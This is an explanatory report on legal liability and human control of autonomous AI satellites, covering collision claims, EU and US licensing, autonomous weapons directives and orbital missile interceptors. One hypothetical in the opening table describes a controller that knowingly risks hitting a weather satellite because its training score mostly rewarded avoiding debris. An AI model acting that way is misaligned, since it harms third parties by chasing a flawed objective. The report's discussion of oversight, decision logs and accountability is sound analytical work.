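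| It did compare them, but State D had published a position that was 5 km wrong | State D, at least in part |
| It calculated a 1 in 50 risk of hitting the weather satellite and moved anyway, because its training score mostly rewarded avoiding debris | Whoever wrote the score, and the company if reasonable tests would have revealed this |
| It chose a safe manoeuvre, but a valve stuck and the thruster fired for too long | Possibly nobody, unless the company knew about the valve |

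To tell these cases apart, investigators would need the positions and uncertainties that the controller received, the manoeuvres it compared, the risk it calculated for each, and the exact software version. They would also need records from the ground, such as training scenarios, test results and the list of known faults.

The onboard log may well be lost in the collision. The satellite acted while out of contact, so unless it had already transmitted the log, State D could use radar to prove only that the satellite had moved. The company could prevent this by making the satellite send a short record over a relay before it fires its thrusters. A 12-kilobyte record would take ten seconds to send at the slow relay speed of 9.6 kilobits a second.

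Even a complete log wouldn't show why a learned controller selected one manoeuvre over another. But if the company has kept the same version of the software, and it gives the same output for the same inputs, experts can rerun it with the recorded data. They can then change one input, such as the weather satellite's position, and see whether the manoeuvre changes.

The company would also have to keep these records for several years. State D has a year to present its claim, and negotiations can take another. If they fail, either side can demand a three-member claims commission. Choosing its chair can take six months, and the commission then has about a year to decide. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would not have them when the commission met. The commission's decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that, and otherwise it is a recommendation.

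The Convention does not oblige State A to hand over the records. Since State D has the burden of proof, a company that keeps poor records may be better off than one that keeps good ones. A licence that required specific logs would remove much of that advantage, and a commission could treat missing records as evidence against the side that should have kept them.

### Why design may matter more than conduct that day

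The company's human controllers did nothing wrong on the night of the collision, because they had no chance to act. If fault depended only on their conduct that night, a company could reduce its legal risk by removing people from decisions. The choices that mattered came earlier, when people let the spacecraft's autonomous controller act without approval, picked its training scenarios and accepted its test results.

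Suppose the developer trained the controller on a million simulated encounters, each with one approaching object, so the controller never had to avoid debris without moving into the path of something else. Operators know that avoiding one object can put a spacecraft in the path of another, and a test with two objects would cost little. It would be reasonable to find the developer at fault for skipping that test, even if the controller had an excellent record.

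The company would answer that its satellites had far fewer close passes after it introduced the system than when people made the decisions. That is a good reason to use the system, but it doesn't excuse leaving out a cheap check that would have made the system safer.

The company could also blame the developer. Article III covers the fault of a state and of "persons for whom it is responsible", and State A would deny that it is responsible for a foreign software firm. The International Institute of Space Law's working group suggests that the fault might lie in the AI's programming, testing or deployment, rather than in the behaviour of the state or anyone for whom it is responsible. State D might then win nothing under the Convention.

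That conclusion is premature because people also test and deploy the controller. The company chose this controller and allowed it to fire the thrusters, and State A is responsible for the company under Article VI. The gap exists only if a careful company could not have found the defect. In that case, State D might sue the developer under a national product liability law. The working group quotes contracts in which some AI suppliers disclaim liability for what their software produces. Such a clause could stop the company from recovering its losses, but State D is not a party to the contract.

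After a collision, the missing test tends to look obvious, which makes it easy to judge a design unfairly. A commission would need to compare the company's work with what good engineers were doing when the system was approved. Published standards for testing such software would help both sides, since a company could also use them to show it had been careful.

### What the working group recommends

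Several of the International Institute of Space Law's recommendations would help with the collision case. The working group wants states to require detailed information about a satellite's AI before they license the satellite, including what the AI can do, where it fails and how the operator will limit the risks. It also recommends regular audits, decision logs and clear chains of command. States already tell the United Nations the general function of each craft they register, and the group suggests that they also describe the craft's AI and update the entry when the software changes.

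Disclosure before licensing is probably the most useful of these. A company that had to list the situations its tests did not cover might notice that it had not tested for two approaching objects. If it flew anyway, State D would have much better evidence of fault. But the list would be of little use if nobody at the licensing authority could understand it.

The group recommends that operators keep supervisory control, particularly on high-risk missions. But communication delays can make intervention impractical, so it favours strict control for dangerous operations and more freedom for others. It gives the example of a space agency that requires people to review an AI's navigation decisions. In the collision case, a review at the next contact would have come too late. The company would have needed a relay link, or a rule that the satellite could move by itself only if the danger would arrive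 before the next contact.

The group divides responsibility between companies in a fairly conventional way. Operators would answer for risks during the mission, and developers for defects in the design or updates. The group also wants the law to state explicitly that AI software is part of a "space object". That wording wouldn't change the collision case, since the satellite did the damage, but it could matter if software on the ground sent a harmful command.

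A bolder proposal, drawn from aviation and shipping, would make operators strictly liable, so a claimant would have to prove only that an incident happened and caused the damage. State D would no longer have to explain a neural network's decision. Operators would also have to carry insurance, and an international fund would pay for damage beyond their cover.

Strict liability works well when one side is clearly the victim. If both satellites had moved, each operator might have to pay for the other's loss, and they would again argue about who caused the collision. Careful and careless operators would also owe the same amount for the same accident. Insurers could correct for this by charging careless operators more, but they would want the same logs and test results to tell which ones were careless.

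### The proposed EU Space Act

The treaties bind states, so an operator's daily obligations come mostly from national law. The European Commission proposed the EU Space Act on 25 June 2025 to give EU members a common set of rules. Greenberg Traurig's *European Space And Satellite Law Report* (2026) notes that the Act would apply to operators well beyond the EU's borders. The European Parliament's *EU space law* records that ministers broadly supported the Act's aims in December 2025 but wanted it simplified.

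The EU Space Act is still a proposal. On 19 November 2026, the European Parliament's industry committee approved its version by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* reports that the committee also backed opening negotiations with the member states. A year earlier, ISS Tracker's *European Parliament member sees support for EU Space Act there* had reported hopes for a first vote by summer 2026, adoption in 2027 and application around the end of the decade. The vote came several months late, so the other dates may slip too.

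Some of the draft rules concern who can command a satellite. According to Mondaq's *Beyond NIS 2*, the Commission's text and a compromise from the member states would make operators manage risks from design to disposal. Control centres and spacecraft would have to verify each other's identity. Operators would have to encrypt commands where the risk justified it, and let testers attack their systems before launch and at least every three years afterwards. The Parliament's committee would delete the specific rules on encryption and attack testing and rely on the EU's general cybersecurity law instead.

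These rules would help keep intruders from taking over a satellite, but they would not by themselves give the rightful operator real control over it.

The committee also wants faster decisions. WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026) reports that, with exceptions, some applications would count as approved if the authority missed its deadline. Automatic approval is reasonable for a satellite that closely resembles ones already in orbit, but it would be a mistake for a new learned controller. Licensing may be the state's best chance to examine the software, and an overworked authority could miss the deadline before anyone had read the application.

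### American licensing and talks at the United Nations

In the United States, the FCC licenses radio use, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses private launches and re-entries, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration has handled licences for private satellites that photograph Earth. The company in the collision case would need all three kinds of approval if it were American and launched from the United States. Each agency would review only its own part of the mission, so an applicant could satisfy all three without anyone having examined how the collision-avoidance software was trained.

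American officials oppose the European plan. UNN's *US opposed the EU's new space law* (2026) reports that about a dozen of them, including staff from these three agencies, met European diplomats in Brussels on the day of the committee's vote. They objected that American space law doesn't impose its requirements on foreign companies in this way. The committee wants to recognise another country's rules as equivalent for only four years, with a possible one-year extension, and only if that country opens its market to European operators in return. An American operator may therefore eventually have to satisfy two sets of rules for the same satellite.

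The International Institute of Space Law's working group proposes a new group on AI within the legal subcommittee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. The new group would start with non-binding guidelines, which might later become binding. Non-binding guidelines can't compel a state to disclose a log, but a claims commission could use them as evidence of what careful operators do.

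### Whether the EU AI Act reaches spacecraft

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The International Institute of Space Law's working group explains that the Act can cover a satellite operated from outside the EU if people inside the EU use the system's output. The group thinks many current uses, including autonomous navigation, might not count as high-risk. Docking with a commercial space station could count as high-risk in future, because people would be on board.

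The Act's oversight duties would therefore probably not apply to the collision-avoidance system, even if the company sold all its pictures in Europe. The Act mainly protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a collision between two uncrewed satellites may not injure anyone. The operator could still follow the EU's voluntary ethical guidelines on human oversight.

The working group also states that the Act prohibits AI-driven satellites designed to destroy or disable other satellites. This is doubtful. The banned practices it cites from the Act are things like social scoring and manipulating people's behaviour. It also acknowledges that the Act excludes AI developed for military, defence or national security purposes, and a satellite built to attack others would almost certainly fall under that exclusion.

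## Autonomous defence and the use of force in orbit

Many of the rules for civil satellites do not apply to military ones, even though military satellites are the most likely to be used to harm someone deliberately. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, report that on 14 September 2026 the US Secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, said for the first time that the United States has "space control" weapons in orbit. If such a weapon damaged another country's satellite, that country might decide within hours whether to retaliate, long before any claims commission could meet.

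### When a mistake harms someone else

AstroForge launched Odin with an estimated 30 per cent chance of success, which was defensible because the company and its backers bore most of the loss. It would be wrong to accept the same odds for a satellite that decides whether to attack another country's satellite, because the people who depend on the other satellite gain nothing from the decision and had no say in how the software makes it.

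Harm to others therefore calls for stricter control than harm to one's own mission, but real-time human approval is only one way to provide it. Automated systems destroy stray rockets without such approval, which makes people on the ground safer. Designers can also demand better evidence that the software works, set tighter limits, and choose a harmless default for when the software's confidence is low.

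The next table grades five actions by what a mistake would cost. The limits in the last column are suggestions.

| Action | Cost of acting by mistake | Can people undo it? | What the satellite might do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evading an approaching craft | Propellant and perhaps a gap in service | Mostly | Dodge, after checking the new path for other satellites |
| Approaching another state's satellite | Alarm, and possibly a collision | Yes, if it keeps its distance | Wait at a set distance until a person lets it go closer |
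| Jamming that satellite | Lost service for everyone who uses it | Usually | Jam an attacker for a few minutes, if a commander has allowed this for the current crisis |
| Striking it | The satellite, years of debris and perhaps a war | No | Nothing |
| Intercepting a missile from orbit | Somebody's rocket, perhaps with a crew | No | Fire only after a person has confirmed that an attack is under way |

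Software that is accurate enough for the first row may not be accurate enough for the fourth. Suppose a satellite sees 1,000 close passes a year, one of them hostile, and its software recognises 99 per cent of hostile passes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent ones. It will raise about 11 alarms a year, ten of them false. Moving in response to those false alarms would waste some propellant, while shooting would destroy ten innocent satellites.

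Missile interception differs from the other cases because failing to act can also kill people, by letting a warhead reach a city. A satellite that does not fire on another satellite usually risks only itself. Lack of time is therefore a much stronger argument for autonomy in missile defence than in fights between satellites.

### The case for delegated defence

The essay in The Space Review about the threatened early-warning satellite argues that armed forces must let satellites defend themselves. Its claim about signal travel time does not hold in geostationary orbit, where the chain of command causes most of the delay. It is right, however, that jamming, sensor dazzling and cyberattacks can cut the link altogether. A satellite that has lost contact can use only the authority that people have already given it.

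According to the essay, nobody has properly settled what autonomous spacecraft may decide for themselves. The US Space Force's main doctrine document (April 2025) covers orbital and electromagnetic warfare but doesn't address this. The essay gives the example of Jackal, a manoeuvrable spacecraft from the company True Anomaly. If a Jackal decided by itself to approach a hostile craft and this caused a diplomatic crisis, the state would be responsible under the Outer Space Treaty, but that wouldn't establish who had authorised the approach or which officer was responsible.

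The essay proposes an "authority architecture", a set of rules in both doctrine and software. The rules would specify which decisions a machine may make in which scenarios, the legal basis for each, and how responsibility leads back up the chain of command. The Space Force would build it in three steps:

1. Write into doctrine the thresholds beyond which a craft may decide alone, and who is responsible if it decides wrongly.
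2. Have Space Futures Command, which is designing the future force, require hardware locks and other constraints from the start.
3. Record every autonomous decision, so that the chain of command can audit it once contact returns.

The essay recommends doing this before 2027, when it predicts autonomous manoeuvring will move from demonstrations to operational missions. It argues that adding such controls to finished satellites would fail technically and create serious risks to national security.

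This is sensible and resembles the advance control directive for the asteroid probe, but the essay gives no thresholds, which are the hardest part. It also treats dodging and "defensive countermeasures" as one decision, though dodging needs much less authority than firing at someone.

A hardware lock could keep a weapon's firing circuit unpowered until a coded command arrives from Earth, but an enemy could then disarm the satellite by jamming its uplink. To prevent this, a commander could unlock the weapon for six hours when a crisis begins, after which it would lock again automatically. The satellite could then defend itself while out of contact, but only during a period that a person had chosen with current information. However, nobody could withdraw the permission if the crisis ended in the second hour and the link was still down.

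### Reading the log afterwards

In the third step, which the essay calls "deferred accountability", the satellite would store its decisions in a log that nobody can secretly alter. One common method is to add to each record a code calculated from the record before it, so that an altered record no longer matches the code in the next one.

A log can't give anyone control over a decision the satellite has already made. Suppose a satellite wrongly fires on another country's satellite at 02:00, contact returns at 05:00, and reviewers find the error at 09:00. By then the other country has had seven hours to respond. The log may show who chose the faulty threshold, but it comes too late to protect the satellite that was hit or anyone hurt in retaliation.

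Reviewing an autonomous action afterwards can help people control later decisions. If a hundred satellites run the same software, reviewers can switch off a faulty rule in all of them at once. This works well for frequent, minor actions such as evasive manoeuvres, but badly for strikes, because a country may not get a second chance and all hundred satellites might make the same mistake during a single three-hour blackout.

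The log would therefore be most useful before anyone gives the satellite authority to fire. The software could run in shadow mode for a year, recording what it would have attacked, and officers could compare each choice with what they later learned about the supposed threat. Reviewing that record would give them real control, because they could still refuse to arm the satellite.

A secure log can still contain false information. A secure log on DART, the spacecraft that hit MUBLCOM in 2005, could have recorded that it was 130 metres away and backing off. The essay also leaves the audit to the chain of command, which may be reluctant to find itself at fault. The other country would have to accept its opponent's word that the attack was a software error, presumably without seeing the log.

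### The American rule on human judgement

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, so the right level can vary between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. The directive doesn't require manual control. People can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and they can do much of this before they switch it on.

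Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The 2023 text sets several requirements for such weapons:

- Before formal development, three senior officials must approve the weapon: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the forces field it, a second review replaces the research official with the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.
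- Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator.
- Operators must have training and a display they can readily understand.
- If the weapon's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, testers must examine it again.

The directive's main weakness for satellites is its narrow scope. It doesn't apply to cyber capabilities or unarmed craft, so an unarmed satellite needs no approval under the directive to approach a rival's early-warning satellite, although doing so could start a crisis. The senior review covers autonomous weapons that kill people or use kinetic force, so a satellite that only jams others might not require it. Realistic testing is also difficult, since nobody can rehearse a battle in orbit without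 endangering other satellites.

The 2023 wording was still current in June 2026, according to *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press article published by Broadband Breakfast. On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum on military AI. *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's analysis published on Mondaq, explains that the memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The analysis warns that the update could radically change American policy.

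The memorandum calls for AI systems to "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The White House added that they should be steerable and controllable (Gokmen, 2026, *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise*). This standard differs from requiring human judgement over the use of force. A satellite that attacks everything in a zone its commander has marked respects the chain of command, even if no person has judged any of the targets.

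NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished US targeting doctrine that the military also revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes current practice as a person starting each action. It foresees systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and says that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements can both be true, because the official described current practice and the doctrine's passage on autonomous systems describes a possible future.

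Congress has responded mainly by asking for information. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, report on autonomous weapons every year until the end of 2029, and notify Congress of any waiver. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

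Article 36 would still find the directive too weak, because it allows one decision to cover many attacks. Suppose a commander activates an armed satellite for two weeks and it fires at four craft. If the satellite passed its reviews and stayed within its limits, she may well have complied with the directive. Article 36 would require her to judge each attack on current information, and the fourth target may have changed hands since she activated the satellite.

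The directive is better on testing and approval, where it names the responsible officials, while Article 36's condition is better for catching outdated information. A commander could often satisfy both, because targets in orbit are few and most follow predictable paths for weeks, but this would be harder in missile defence.

### Dual-use satellites and the law of war

The law of armed conflict applies in orbit, although it was written mostly with Earth in mind. The working group of the International Institute of Space Law bases this on Article III of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to follow international law in space. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines an "attack" as an act of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". A satellite that shoots at an approaching craft to protect itself is therefore carrying out an attack, and the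 same rules apply. It is less clear whether jamming counts as violence. The group remarks that the word "violence" is losing its significance for AI, whose attacks may not be physical, and that experts still debate what counts as an armed conflict in space.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying or disabling it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A commercial satellite that photographs farms and floods but also sells pictures to an army may qualify while the army uses those pictures to choose targets. It probably stops qualifying as soon as the army switches to another supplier.

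An attacking satellite can measure another satellite's orbit and detect its radio signals, but it can't observe a sales contract. People with access to intelligence have to supply that information, and it can go out of date while the attacker is out of contact. The working group also describes a defensive satellite that mistakes a civilian satellite's manoeuvres for hostile behaviour and destroys it. The group reports that Russia regards dual-use satellites as legitimate targets. A permanent onboard list of such satellites would be easy to program, but relying on it would skip the test that the rule requires at the time of each attack.

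Even if the satellite is a military objective, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the direct military advantage. The harm includes lost flood warnings as well as debris. Suppose a strike leaves 1,000 dangerous fragments, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of hitting a working civilian satellite. If they stay up for 50 years, the expected number of collisions is

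1,000 × 0.00001 × 50 = 0.5

In a very low orbit, where they might fall within a month, it is less than 0.001. These figures are invented, but they show that the same strike could be acceptable at one height and excessive at another. Software could do this calculation instantly, but a person would still have to decide how much military advantage justifies that risk to bystanders' satellites. A commander can decide that before the satellite goes out of contact only if she can foresee what the strike would achieve.

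Precaution requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. Suppose a weapon takes 40 minutes to reach its target, and after ten minutes an analyst recognises the target as a weather satellite. She can order the weapon to turn away if the link is working, but otherwise the weapon would have to detect the mistake itself. Military necessity permits only what is indispensable for a legitimate aim, so it favours milder methods. If ten minutes of jamming would protect a troop movement, destroying the satellite is hard to justify.

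The working group concludes that a human should always supervise AI satellites used for targeting. It also suggests that states could ban autonomous attacks on critical satellites, as well as strikes that create debris. A ban on debris-creating strikes would be useful whether software or a human chose the target, because the debris is equally dangerous in both cases.

Its call for constant supervision is harder to defend as a reading of existing law. The group itself quotes a 2019 conclusion by a UN expert group that people must make certain judgements in good faith, based on "the information available to them at the time". Under the experts' guiding principles, people and machines can also interact at various stages of a weapon's lifecycle. These texts seem to allow judgements before an attack as long as the information behind them still holds, which is a large assumption for a satellite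 that has been out of contact for six hours during a war.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Those expert discussions take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that Brazil, Austria and five others proposed formal negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so any party can block a decision.

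Under the compromise, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the group will recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate binding rules. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It also pointed to an October UN committee resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument.

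The final session ran past four in the morning while delegates argued over a few words. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), some formal meetings had already been cancelled because of Russian objections to procedure, and some observers think states should prepare for a process outside the convention. That process could move faster because it wouldn't require consensus, but the countries most likely to put weapons in orbit might stay away.

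Satellites don't appear in the press accounts of the conference, and it is uncertain whether a future instrument would cover them. The talks are about "lethal" autonomous weapons, for which states have no agreed definition. A satellite that disables another uncrewed satellite may kill nobody, so a narrow definition could exclude it. The Red Cross definition that the International Institute of Space Law working group quotes covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so it would include such a satellite. The working group thinks the convention's guiding principles can extend to space, but this is a scholarly argument and isn't binding. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional ones. If diplomats want orbital weapons covered, they should write that into the text, since a country with such weapons will otherwise argue that they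 were never included.

### Missile interceptors in orbit

The United States is developing weapons that would give this question practical consequences. Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, may include interceptors in low orbit that attack missiles during launch, in mid-flight or as they glide towards their targets. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that the Space Force has made 20 agreements, worth up to $3.2 billion in total, with 12 companies and plans a demonstration in 2028. ExecutiveGov's *Gen. Guetlein* reports that prototype flight tests should begin in 2027. The Pentagon has not decided whether to produce the interceptors.

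General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more and more automation as the threat accelerates. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in the system. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, wants to replace isolated systems that rely on human-speed decisions with an automated network that can respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación.

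Guetlein's promise covers peacetime, when the system would normally have no targets. It is still valuable because almost every unexpected launch in peacetime is a test or is carrying a satellite or crew to orbit, and a false alarm could start a war. But in an actual attack, the person may be out of the loop.

Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome but ask who would decide that the threat has accelerated, and what would happen if an enemy learned how to trigger the change. They note that an interceptor can reach a missile under thrust only briefly, and only when the interceptor's orbit brings it within range. In a large attack, the system must match hundreds of missiles to interceptors while ignoring decoys and debris, with "no time for a human decision on each shot".

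A person probably wouldn't have time to approve each shot, but may still have time to make one decision about the whole attack. Suppose a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds, and the interceptor must reach it before they stop. If detection and tracking take 45 seconds and the interceptor needs 90 seconds to reach the missile, 45 seconds remain for a decision. An officer who had to approve 100 shots separately would have less than half a second for each. If she only had to confirm that an attack was under way, she would have all 45 seconds, and software could then assign the interceptors.

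Forty-five seconds would be useful only to an officer who had rehearsed the decision and had reliable data in front of her. The arrangement also treats a whole operation as one attack, which is what Article 36 feared. But each target would be a missile in flight, which is much easier to identify than a dual-use satellite. The officer's approval could also be limited to launches from certain areas during the next ten minutes, so that a crewed rocket launched from another continent would not become a target.

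People have to write and practise such rules before the interceptors are ready. Gopalaswamy and Dant cite Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds because people wrote the rules beforehand and tested them against thousands of real launches. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because destroying a rocket by mistake is more serious than sending people to shelters unnecessarily.

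The two writers reviewed the Golden Dome awards and found interceptors, satellites and launches, but no rule for connecting sensors to weapons and no test of such a rule. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* reports Guetlein's description of the four tests that competitors must pass. The first covers the design and its components, the second requires building something that can fly, the third requires showing that it works in space, and the fourth requires showing that it works as part of Golden Dome. All 12 companies had passed the first test by August 2026. The Pentagon could still add a simulated attack to the fourth test, with an officer who has to distinguish a civilian launch from the attack in the time the system would actually give her.
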